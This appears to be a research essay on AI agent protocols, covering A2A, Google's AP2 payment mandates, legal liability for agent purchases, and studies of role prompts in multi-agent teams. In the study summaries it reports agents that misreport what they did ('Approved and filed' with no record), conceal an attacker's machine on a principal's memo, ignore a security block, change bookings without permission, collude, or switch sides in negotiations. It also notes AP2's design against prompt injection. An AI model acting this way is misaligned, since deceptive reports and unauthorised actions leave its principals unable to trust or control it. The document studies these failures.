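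Other reports suggest that far fewer organisations use A2A than support it. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)* (Dougherty, 2026) recommends A2A and notes that many development frameworks support it, but acknowledges that usage is still low and that even the most advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. Eon fits this description fairly well, since about twenty of its specialists never needed A2A. Backing a standard also takes a company little effort, so wide support is consistent with low use.

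Defenders of A2A can reply that a protocol spreads because it requires little. FIPA required more, and developers ignored its formal definitions. If A2A had required every company to agree on liability, quality standards and the meaning of a refusal, most of its backers might never have joined. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, explain part of the difficulty with a trade-off from earlier work on a protocol called Agora. A protocol can't be at its best in handling many kinds of message, running efficiently and being easy to adopt all at once. They expect several protocols in layers instead of one that does everything, in which case liability could belong to a layer above A2A.

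The reply is good, but it suits MCP better than A2A. A2A requires little commitment, yet Predoaia and colleagues needed about 50% more code to use it. Yuan and colleagues found that developers put what the protocol leaves out into prompts and custom code, which makes systems harder to connect and maintain. A company that runs both agents can manage this, as Eon did. Two companies that have never dealt with each other would need to agree on the same extensions, or sign a contract, before either could rely on the other's work. Payment extensions are one attempt at this, but when Kang and Diponegoro looked in June 2026, nobody had proposed an extension for governance.

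## Roles in payments made by AI agents

A2A leaves liability to other agreements, which matters most when the delegated task involves spending money. Card companies long ago settled who is liable when a human buys something, using a protocol with roles for people, machines and institutions.

### The four parties to a card payment

The cardholder pays the merchant, and each has a bank. The cardholder's bank, called the issuer, provides the card and approves or declines each payment. The merchant's bank, called the acquirer, collects the money for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks and writes the rules that both must follow.

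When Alice buys a pair of shoes for $199, the shop sends a request to the acquirer, which passes it through the network to her bank. The bank responds within seconds. The shop receives the money later, minus fees, and Alice repays her bank at the end of the month.

The network is an institution, like the guild in Blanes, but it admits most participants indirectly. It admits banks, and the issuing banks then admit cardholders while the acquiring banks admit merchants. Alice has probably never agreed to anything with the network, and the shop follows the network's rules because its contract with the acquirer requires it to. These contracts let Alice and the shop do business without knowing each other, since each mainly has to trust its own bank.

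If the shoes never arrive, Alice complains to her bank. The network's rules list the grounds for a dispute, which include goods that never came, goods that didn't match their description, and payments that somebody else made with the card. If her complaint fits one of them, the bank reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback. The acquirer has to return the money and takes it from the shop, or bears the loss itself if the shop has gone bankrupt. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as proof of delivery. If the banks still disagree, the network decides.

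Who bears the loss from fraud often depends on who checked what. When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the merchant usually bears the loss. If the card issuer confirmed the buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, the system behind the code or app prompt at some online checkouts, the issuer usually bears it instead.

### Five roles for a purchase by an agent

All of this assumes that a person clicked "buy". Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply the evidence that a person's click would otherwise provide when a program makes the purchase. AP2 works as an extension to A2A and to a separate protocol for online shopping. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines five roles.

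| Role | Job | What it has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the order and makes the purchase | That it isn't using one authorisation for two orders |
| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is authorising and obtains her consent | That the user has approved |
| Credential provider | Supplies the means of payment, as a digital wallet does | That the agent may use this card for this payment |
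| Merchant | Sets the terms of the order and fulfils it | That the agent may buy these items |
| Merchant's payment processor | Processes the payment | That the payment credential covers this order |

The card network and the issuer do the same work as before, behind these five roles. One company can hold several or all of the five.

The trusted surface must not use a language model. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use one to communicate, but their checks must run in ordinary code. These rules guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker uses text on a web page or in a message to take control of a model. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, nobody can currently prevent it, so the designers treat every agent as a potential attacker, including the user's own.

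### Mandates

A mandate is a signed record of what the user authorised. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the network. Both contain a hash of the order, a short code that changes if the order changes, so nobody can attach a payment mandate to different goods.

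A closed mandate authorises one specific order. An open mandate sets limits within which the agent may place an order later.

| Document | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| The order | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | User |
| Closed mandates | User | Shopping agent |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

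"User" in this table can mean either that the user's own wallet signs with her key, or that the company providing the shopping agent signs after she approves on a screen the company controls.

### Buying shoes with Alice present

Alice asks her agent for shoes. The agent puts together an order with a shop, and the shop signs the order to signal that it will fulfil it. This is a clearer commitment than any message in A2A. The agent asks the credential provider which cards Alice has, picks one and draws up the two closed mandates.

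The trusted surface, perhaps the wallet on her phone, shows Alice the order and the card. She approves with a fingerprint, and the wallet signs the checkout mandate and the payment mandate. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a token that stands in for the card and is tied to this purchase. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with its own order, and the payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order. The payment then goes to Alice's bank, which can still ask her to confirm it.

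According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout could often replace these steps, because Alice has seen the final order and approved it herself. AP2 is more useful when she isn't there.

### Buying shoes with Alice absent

Suppose Alice wants one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, the example used in the documentation, but has to leave before the shop has them in stock. The agent first repeats back what it thinks she wants. It then drafts open mandates that allow it to buy one pair from one named shop, for at most $200, within the next hour. Alice approves these limits on the trusted surface. The mandates also name a key that belongs to the agent, so another program that stole them couldn't use them.

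The shoes come into stock at $199. The agent gets a signed order from the shop, signs the closed mandates with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the product and its own name against Alice's limits, and the credential provider checks the price and the payee. The agent has to withhold any limits that aren't relevant to this purchase. If the shop doubts that the order fits those limits, it can return an error that brings Alice back to approve the order in person.

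The safeguard against reusing an open mandate looks weak. After using the mandate for one order, the shopping agent must not use it for another unless it receives a receipt rejecting the first. This rule relies on the role that the designers trust least. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject duplicates, but they don't have to. The documentation describes the worst-case loss as strictly bounded, but if an agent reuses a mandate with a $200 limit, the loss stays within that limit only if somebody catches the duplicate order. The documentation suggests putting ordinary code between the model and its key, which should help unless the agent's provider is dishonest.

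### The wrong shoes

An agent can also buy the wrong thing without breaking any limit. In the documentation's example, the approved product has a title, "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", and a product code, but only the code includes the size. Suppose Alice wears a size 9 and the agent enters the code for an 8. If the screen shows her only the title, she will probably approve the purchase. The agent then buys a size 8 for $199, and the purchase passes every check.

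AP2 specifies which role makes each check, but not who bears a loss. Its designers want to give the card networks evidence on which to base their own rules. Here the evidence favours the shop, since the mandate covers exactly the product the shop sent. If the agent had ordered an 8 under a mandate for a 9, the shop should have rejected the order. If the shop had accepted the order, the mandate would be evidence against it.

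The evidence is also split between parties. The shop and the agent hold the checkout mandate, while the payment side holds the payment mandate, which lists the amount and the payee but not the shoes. Alice's bank would have to get the rest from the shop or the agent, and version 0.2 has no automatic way to request it. The specification also leaves out how long anyone must keep these records and how a dispute should end.

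Under the usual card rules Alice has a weak case. The shoes match their description, and she authorised the payment, so it wasn't fraud. US federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but the limit doesn't cover purchases that the holder authorised.

The buyer's best remedy is to return the purchase, and this doesn't depend on the agent. The shop in the documentation's example accepts returns for 30 days, and consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days. A concert ticket for the wrong night would usually be harder to return.

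She could also claim against the company that provides the agent, if its terms allow it. That company seems the right party to pay, because it is the one that could have prevented the mistake, by displaying the size or testing the agent better. But neither AP2 nor the card rules require it to pay, and most people won't sue over a pair of shoes.

### When software accepts an offer

The law has mostly treated the agent's purchase as Alice's. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that it had adopted in July 2024. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, and it leaves consumer protection law in place. It contains three rules that bear on agents:

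- A contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what the software did (article 5).
- The software's action belongs to whomever the parties have agreed on or, if they haven't agreed, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A surprising result doesn't change this (article 7).
- The other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it (article 8, which countries may leave out).

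Article 7 identifies the person behind the action but not who is liable for it. The guide to the law starts from the principle that a business using such a system bears the risk of what the system produces, and article 8 is a limited exception.

The exception could protect the collector whose program bid £3,000 for lot 12 instead of £300. She had set a limit, so she couldn't reasonably have expected the bid. If the auction house had her limit on file, or if similar lots sell for £250, it should have known something was wrong and can't hold her to the price. If the lot might really be worth £3,000, the auction house could reasonably take the bid as genuine. The exception wouldn't help Alice, because a shop has no reason to question an order for size 8.

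The United States adopted similar rules a generation earlier. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act (2000) upholds such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Uniform Act also lets people undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 11 for 1 on a site that gives no chance to correct it. This protects Alice when she deals with the shop's software, but not when she deals with her own. In the official comment, the drafters anticipated programs that would act autonomously and left courts room to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

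Companies have had little success in blaming the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system can't defend against a claim for harm by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

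Another of their cases is more promising for Alice. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a US court allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The agent in the legal sense was the company, not its program. If a court took the same view of a shopping agent's provider, the provider might owe Alice some of the duties that a human assistant would.

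Alice's permission also doesn't oblige a shop to deal with her agent. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, arguing that Perplexity's shopping agent had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, although the customers had given theirs. Under AP2, each merchant decides which agents to trust.

### Who agreed to buy the shoes

UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own, and its drafters avoided the word "decision" so as not to imply that they have one. The drafters considered a rule that a person's intentions could be inferred from how a system was designed and used, but left the matter to judges.

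In AP2, the agent signs the closed mandate, which looks like acceptance, but its key has authority only because Alice's open mandate names it. If the purchase goes wrong, nobody can make the agent pay. Alice knew the terms, could have refused them and gave a sign of acceptance, so only she agreed. She agreed to any purchase within her limits.

The size 8 shoes are a harder case. Gilbert's Betty hadn't agreed to her contract, because she thought she was giving an autograph. Alice knew she was authorising a purchase and missed a detail, so she is more like someone who signs without reading the small print. But if the screen never displayed the size, she had no chance to notice it, and it's doubtful that she agreed to it.

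So Alice's agreement depends almost entirely on the trusted surface. This is a problem when one company runs the agent, the screen and the signing key. In the documentation's example of an open mandate, the agent provider signs with its own key. This signature proves that the company vouched for Alice's consent, but the company would have a stake in any dispute over a misleading screen. A signature from a key in a wallet provided by her bank would be better evidence.

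### Standards under construction

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes version 0.2 as still a pre-release. The alliance is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent as starting points for a new standard (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Verifiable Intent combines a consumer's identity, her instructions and the result of the purchase in one tamper-resistant record. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* describes it as aligned with AP2. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group.

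EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has found that signatures alone don't show whether an agent's purchases stay within a total spending limit. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that may spend $300 a month on groceries. If it spends $70, $90 and $80, a fourth purchase of $75 exceeds the limit, although the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A signed mandate proves that the limit is $300 but not that only $60 is left. AP2 lets users set a budget and requires somebody to track the total, which is easy for a single credential provider but difficult if the agent pays through several.

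In September, EMVCo (2026) published a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared record that the parties to a payment could consult and update before, during and after a purchase. This would solve the grocery problem and might also make it easier for Alice's bank to find out what she had authorised. Customers would lose some privacy, because more companies could look up what they have told their agents to buy, whereas AP2 tries to show each party as little as possible. EMVCo is also considering ways to identify agents and to mark payments that involve one.

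Other schemes cover related parts of a purchase. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports an effort to connect the payment companies' protocols. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Sierra, Meta, Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others are writing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses.

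Blycha and colleagues argue that current agent protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They mainly criticise MCP and A2A. AP2 answers part of their objection because its mandates record a grant of authority, but a mandate doesn't establish that the person understood what she was granting, or who pays when the agent misunderstands her. Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person, though as its designers they have an interest in the idea. A registry would help Alice find the provider, but she would still need a rule that makes the provider pay.

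Businesses can write such a rule for themselves. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms with UNCITRAL for companies that contract through software (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026), though the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved them. Consumers rarely get to negotiate terms, and they seem cautious so far about letting agents pay. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise the payment.

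## Roles assigned to language models in their prompts

A role in a team of language models usually requires much less than the signed mandate Alice's shopping agent needed before it could spend her money. A developer writes a few sentences at the top of each model's prompt, telling one it is the planner, another it is the coder and a third it is the reviewer, and the models start work. Often they are all copies of one model and differ only in those sentences and in what the developer's program shows them. Their roles are assigned to them, as the auctioneer's was, but the auctioneer had first accepted a job.

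### Teams modelled on an office

In 2023 Guohao Li and colleagues built CAMEL, in which two chat models worked through a task by talking to each other. The prompts made one the user, who gave instructions, and the other the assistant, who carried them out. Sometimes the two swapped roles and the assistant started giving the instructions, even though the prompts included a rule against it.

MetaGPT and ChatDev, from the same year, imitated software companies. MetaGPT had a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester, who passed each other documents of a fixed kind, such as a list of requirements or a design. ChatDev took a program through design, coding and testing in a series of two-way chats, such as one between a programmer and a reviewer.

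Two years later, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined how such teams fail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Human experts read 150 traces, which are complete records of a run, and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a list called MAST. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then used the list to label 1,642 traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev.

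Disobeying the role made up 1.5% of the failures, and disobeying the task made up 11.8%. The percentages for all 14 types of failure add up to 100, so they seem to be shares of all the failures found. They don't measure how many runs had a model that disobeyed its role.

The 1.5% also covers only open breaches, such as a reviewer who starts writing the program. A reviewer who approves a faulty program has stayed in the role but done it badly, and this is classified in MAST as a verification failure. So the figure could be small even if agents performed their roles poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes such cases among forecasting agents. In one, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority gave way. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether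 the earlier ones had any evidence. These are single cases, but no agent in them had to leave its role for the team to fail.

### Newer models with separate principals

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in a harder setting. Each agent worked for a different principal, had private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. From more than 2,500 runs in areas such as law, commerce and security, the researchers identified 20 kinds of failure. They report which kinds occur but not how often, so their work can't show whether the share of broken roles has risen or fallen since MAST.

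Some of the failures concern what a role allows its holder to do. In one release task, the agent responsible for security marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the release engineer's agent shipped it anyway. The security agent had kept to its role, but nothing in the system enforced the "BLOCK".

Other agents never used the team. Lead agents in the legal tasks could look up other agents in a directory, but whether they wrote to them depended mostly on whether the task named the documents those agents held. One lead reported that it had not reviewed an expert report "because not provided", although another agent in the directory had the report and the lead had never asked for it.

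No agent in the collection fetched a document again or queried the source a second time to check another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo each other's arithmetic. Factual claims were checked this way only where the system forced it, for example by automatically comparing two files before work could continue. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a system is only as reliable as its least reliable member, unless checks are built into the protocol. That seems right for facts that a single agent supplies.

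### Deleting the role prompts

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tested what role prompts do by removing them from teams of three agents. Each team had a planner, an executor and a reviewer, all played by the same model. They used three models and two sets of problems, one from mathematics competitions and one from science.

In the team without roles, all three agents received the same prompt, which described them as three agents solving a problem together and instructed them to continue the work. The speaking order and the number of calls were the same as in the team with roles. In both teams, the third agent decided when to submit an answer. An evaluator with access to the solution then either accepted the answer or returned a hint, and the team could continue for up to six rounds.

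When given role prompts, the agents largely divided the work as instructed. Most of that division disappeared when each agent was instead asked for its own best answer. But dividing the work didn't make the first submitted answer any more accurate.

After a wrong first answer, the team without roles recovered more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and problem set. The main reason seems to be that the model prompted as reviewer often withheld approval, so its team submitted fewer answers and received fewer hints. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but forced a submission in every round, one model's recovery rate on 400 mathematics problems rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, and they could no longer detect a difference from the team without roles.

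The reviewer's prompt mattered mainly because the role came with the power to submit. In this experiment a cautious reviewer only did harm, because a wrong submission carried no penalty and brought a hint from someone with the answer key. A reviewer who can hold back work is useful where a mistake does damage, as it could in ZipperGen's reviewed plan. Yang and colleagues label the recovery results exploratory.

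A role prompt contains the same duties and prohibitions as older designs such as electronic institutions, but states them in ordinary prose with "nothing to make them bind". The older designs block or punish a breach from outside the agent.

Yang and colleagues tried to enforce the planner's role by giving it a form with no field for a final answer. The planner then couldn't give one, much as a guest in the fish market couldn't bid. Recovery improved, but the gain was statistically significant for only one of the three models. Between 8% and 17% of these runs never finished because an agent used up its allowed attempts without producing a valid form. When those runs are counted as failures, enforcing the roles didn't improve accuracy.

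### One agent with the same budget

A team of four agents makes at least four calls to a model, and a single agent could use the same resources to think for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) therefore held constant the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, and compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. One team had the assigned roles of solver, fact extractor, sceptic and second solver, and another call combined their results.

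With 500 thinking tokens per question, the single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly and the team with roles 36.5%, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. With only 100 tokens, the team scored 36.3% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela found that no system produced useful reasoning with so few tokens. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

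They also give a theoretical reason. Let Y be the right answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that the members of a team pass on. The messages are made out of C, so they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. A planner's summary can omit clues from the material but can't add new ones, so the best possible guess from C is at least as good as the best possible guess from M.

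The argument depends on the single agent making full use of what it reads and being allowed to read everything. Tran and Kiela point out that real models often don't make full use of material that is long or full of distractions, and that a team may then match or outperform the single agent. The second condition fails when the information belongs to different principals. If a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each have a secret price limit, no single agent can replace them both without one side giving its secret away.

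*Beyond Division of Labor* and this experiment support the same conclusion, as we should expect because I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). Assigning copies of one model the roles of planner, coder and reviewer is a weak reason to build a team. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of the field, finds that teams are easiest to justify when the agents differ in their permissions, models, sensors or owners. It adds that a critic who has read the same misleading material as the executor is not an outside check. Where task bidding led to gains, they probably also came from using several different models.

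These experiments used short problems with known answers, and Tran and Kiela used models from 2025 on small budgets. A team might do better on a software project that runs for days, because a single agent would have far more to keep track of. But anyone who claims this for a particular team should compare it with one agent on the same budget, and many reports of success lack this comparison.

### GenCoord's proposals

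*GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol of the same name for agents that actually depend on each other, and tests it in the building game Minecraft. In one task, agent A can see an order for a crafting table, but only agent B can see which of them has to make it. A should hand over planks if the job is B's and the finished table if the job is A's.

In GenCoord, a message is a proposed division of work. A writes what it will do and what it asks B to do afterwards, in a compact code. If the two parts fit together, the program records a pair of commitments in the notation that Singh uses:

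- C(A, B, true, B has the planks)
- C(B, A, B has the planks, the table is in the chest)

A owes B the planks unconditionally, and B owes A the table once the planks have arrived. The program checks both obligations by looking at what the agents are carrying and what is in the chest, so neither agent has to rely on the other's claims.

Zhu and colleagues trained a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) to use this code. They also trained the same model to send the same information as JSON, a common format that spells out the name of every field, and to settle the work in conversation.

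| | Compact code | Same fields in JSON | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Tokens generated per task | 79 | 268 | 266 |
| Bytes sent to the partner | 76 | 303 | 1,061 |
| Median seconds until a commitment | 2.3 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

All three worked, and the code was about three times as fast. Structure alone saved almost no time, because the model had to write just as much in the JSON version as it did in conversation.

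A larger model gives a cleaner comparison because it needed only examples in its prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 768 of 768 trials with the code and 766 of 768 with conversation. Conversation took 2.8 times as many tokens and an average of 6.2 seconds to reach a commitment, compared with 4.3 seconds for the code. The protocol therefore made cooperation faster and reduced token use, but didn't make it noticeably more reliable. Reliability had little room to improve because there were only two agents, the world didn't change and messages always arrived.

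In one version, B can accept the proposal, reject it or make a counter-offer, and A then revises its plan. When B's answers were correct, DeepSeek completed 87% of 480 trials. Zhu and colleagues also ran the trials with answers that swapped which agent had to do the crafting. The agents formed 403 commitments and kept them all, and the product reached the right chest each time. Yet none of the 480 trials counted as a success, because the wrong agent had made the table, as the commitments required.

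### What to put in a message, and what a role must deliver

Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026) found in *What Should Agents Say?* that agents in ordinary teams usually forward everything they write, all of which each later agent has to read again. Their protocol, PACT, limits the shared history to the action the sender took or wants next, the evidence for it, and the result. The sender can still reason privately at any length. Unlike ZipperGen, which fixes who sends a message to whom but not what it contains, PACT restricts the content and not the order of speaking.

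In one test, two agents each received half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, PACT scored 69.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer and used about 6,700 tokens. Free conversation scored 59.5 with 9,400 tokens, and a debate among four agents scored 69.6 with 13,500. PACT's advantage over the debate was therefore almost entirely its lower token use. Across the tests, it used 38.7% fewer tokens on average than the alternatives.

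Each of the three parts seems to matter. Without the action, the score fell to 64.9, and without the evidence it fell to 65.2. When the agents passed on only results, it fell to 64.3 and they used 13% more tokens. An agent that receives only a result doesn't know what its partner wants done with it, and has to find out.

*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) presents SEMAP, a protocol that gives each role a behavioural contract listing what the holder must receive before it starts and what it must deliver. A reviewer, for instance, must receive the code and deliver a review log. SEMAP also gives every message a fixed structure, and lets a task move to its next stage only after a check. Mao, Keung and colleagues compared SEMAP with a team built on MetaGPT, using the same two models for both, and had another model count the failures under MAST's three main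 headings.

| Task | Failures with GPT-4.1 nano | Failures with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 256 → 92 | 112 → 34 |
| Writing whole programs | 103 → 90 | 67 → 29 |
| Finding flaws in C and C++ code | 78 → 56 | 48 → 44 |
| Finding flaws in Python code | 38 → 20 | 55 → 46 |

The reductions are large for short functions and uneven elsewhere. We can't attribute them to the contracts, because Mao and colleagues changed the contracts, the messages and the checks at the same time. They plan to test these separately and to add a single agent for comparison. Given Tran and Kiela's results, the single-agent comparison matters most, since a team can make far fewer mistakes than MetaGPT and still do worse than one agent.

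"Contract" also has a narrow meaning here, which comes from programming. It specifies inputs and outputs, but nobody is owed anything under it and it provides no remedy. If the reviewer delivers nothing, the task stalls or starts again.

### Keeping a role in a long conversation

No model in these experiments was asked whether it was willing to take its role. GenCoord comes closest, since B can accept or refuse a proposal, but in that version a fixed rule decides B's answer without calling a language model. In the DeepSeek conversations, the models did submit their own acceptances. But Zhu and colleagues used different tasks for the two versions, so their results don't show whether an "accept" from a model is worth more than one from a fixed rule.

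A model's acceptance of a role means something only if the model goes on acting as it said it would. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models keep an assigned role. The study ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, about hotel rooms, cars and supplies, and looked for agents that dropped their role and began to talk like their partner. In one example, the customer's agent proposed a package as though it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted it.

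This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of sale. On average, it began between the seventh and eighth turn. Customer agents did it more than seller agents, perhaps because training gives models more practice at serving customers than at acting as customers. The rate barely changed with reasoning effort, at 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% for low, medium and high effort. A prompt that told the agent it represented only the customer helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% whatever the prompt.

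About 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed deal, so counting only completed bookings would not have revealed that a customer's agent was arguing for the hotel.

The best remedy was a protocol change that required every message to include a field naming the sender's role, which lowered the rate to 9%. The researchers couldn't test Gemini this way, so that figure covers only GPT and Claude models, and the real improvement is smaller than a comparison with 33% suggests. Reminding the agents of their roles every few turns worked badly and disrupted the conversation.

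The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5, one of the newest, had the lowest rates. This kind of drift may well become rare, but the newer study by some of the same researchers doesn't measure it.

### Pressure and changes of context

Pressure can come from the other side of a deal. In a scenario from *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a shopper's agent wanted eight tents, and the merchant's agent said that only two were available, although the merchant had 40 in stock. The shopper's agent pointed out that a public shipping record contradicted this and asked the merchant's agent not to close the matter until they had resolved it. When the merchant's agent repeated its claim, the shopper's agent gave up and recorded that it had bought nothing. Sikaroudi's airline agents similarly changed bookings without permission when customers pushed them.

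A conflict between roles can also come from the agent's own principal. In the security scenarios, some agents received a private memo telling them to conceal which machine an attacker had used. They reported the wrong machine even after another agent sent proof of the right one. Such an agent is loyal to its principal but breaks its duty to report the incident accurately. Walch's concept of protocol overlap fits this case well, since the agent holds two roles with incompatible demands. We learn little about its reliability from its failure in one of them.

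A language model acts on the text in its context, so a commitment that drops out of that text no longer influences the model. Agents that delegated work often lost or altered limits their principals had set, such as a maximum price. Other agents acted on approvals that had already expired.

On the other hand, an agent can lose most of its history and still work. Huang and colleagues added PACT to two programs that repair software, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Before each step, PACT deleted the agent's earlier reasoning and kept only short summaries, the tools the agent had used and their results. OpenHands then solved 115 of 500 problems, up from 97. SWE-agent solved 121, down from 128, with half the input. These agents worked alone and had made no commitments, so the test did not measure whether agents keep them. But it suggests that a commitment could survive if the protocol made it part of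 the record that the agent reads at every step. GenCoord does something similar by storing the commitment outside the model.

### Whether "I accept" is agreement

One view is that accepting a role does not commit a model to anything. The model writes "I accept" because its training makes those words likely after such a prompt. Models' reports of their own conduct give this view some support. In one negotiation, an agent reported "Approved and filed", but its lead could find no record of any approval. If we can't rely on a model's account of what it has done, we should be even more careful with its account of what it will do.

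A defender of the model can answer that it is able to refuse, unlike a program that can only return "accepted". When Shekkizhar and colleagues prompted buyers' agents to collude in a market, some models did so nearly every time and others consistently refused. An acceptance from one of the models that refuse therefore carries information. However, the refusals depended on which model was playing the buyer and hardly at all on how the market was set up. That looks more like a settled trait produced by the developer's training than a decision about these particular terms. But people have settled traits too, and we still call an honest person's refusal to cheat a decision. So the evidence doesn't settle what goes on inside the model, and it may be the wrong kind of evidence to do so.

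The opposing view is that a protocol can work without anyone knowing whether an agent really agreed to its role. B needs planks, and it can check its inventory to see whether they have come. Singh's commitments follow from messages, and Burgess would count a dependable door handle as keeping its promise. If an agent does what its role requires 99 times in 100, its partners can plan around it, and knowing whether it "really" agreed wouldn't improve their plans.

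This argument is persuasive for GenCoord, where the program can check every handover. It is much less persuasive for the hotel booking, where nobody in the conversation could see that the customer's agent had changed sides, and the deal went through as normal. Conduct is enough only where someone can observe it and has the standing to object. Perfectly reliable conduct can also serve the wrong plan, as it did for the agents that kept 403 wrong commitments. A seller can use a reliability rate to estimate how often to expect a failure, but not to work out whom to ask for the money when one occurs.

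An experiment could test the two views against each other more directly than these have. It would tell some copies of a model that they hold a role and ask other copies whether they will take it, on terms that a sensible agent should sometimes refuse. Both groups would then run for fifty turns with a persistent partner and a history that the system shortens along the way. If the copies that accepted keep the role better, accepting affects how the model behaves. If both groups drift at the same rate, "I accept" is a message like any other, and its only use is to let the principal be held to it.
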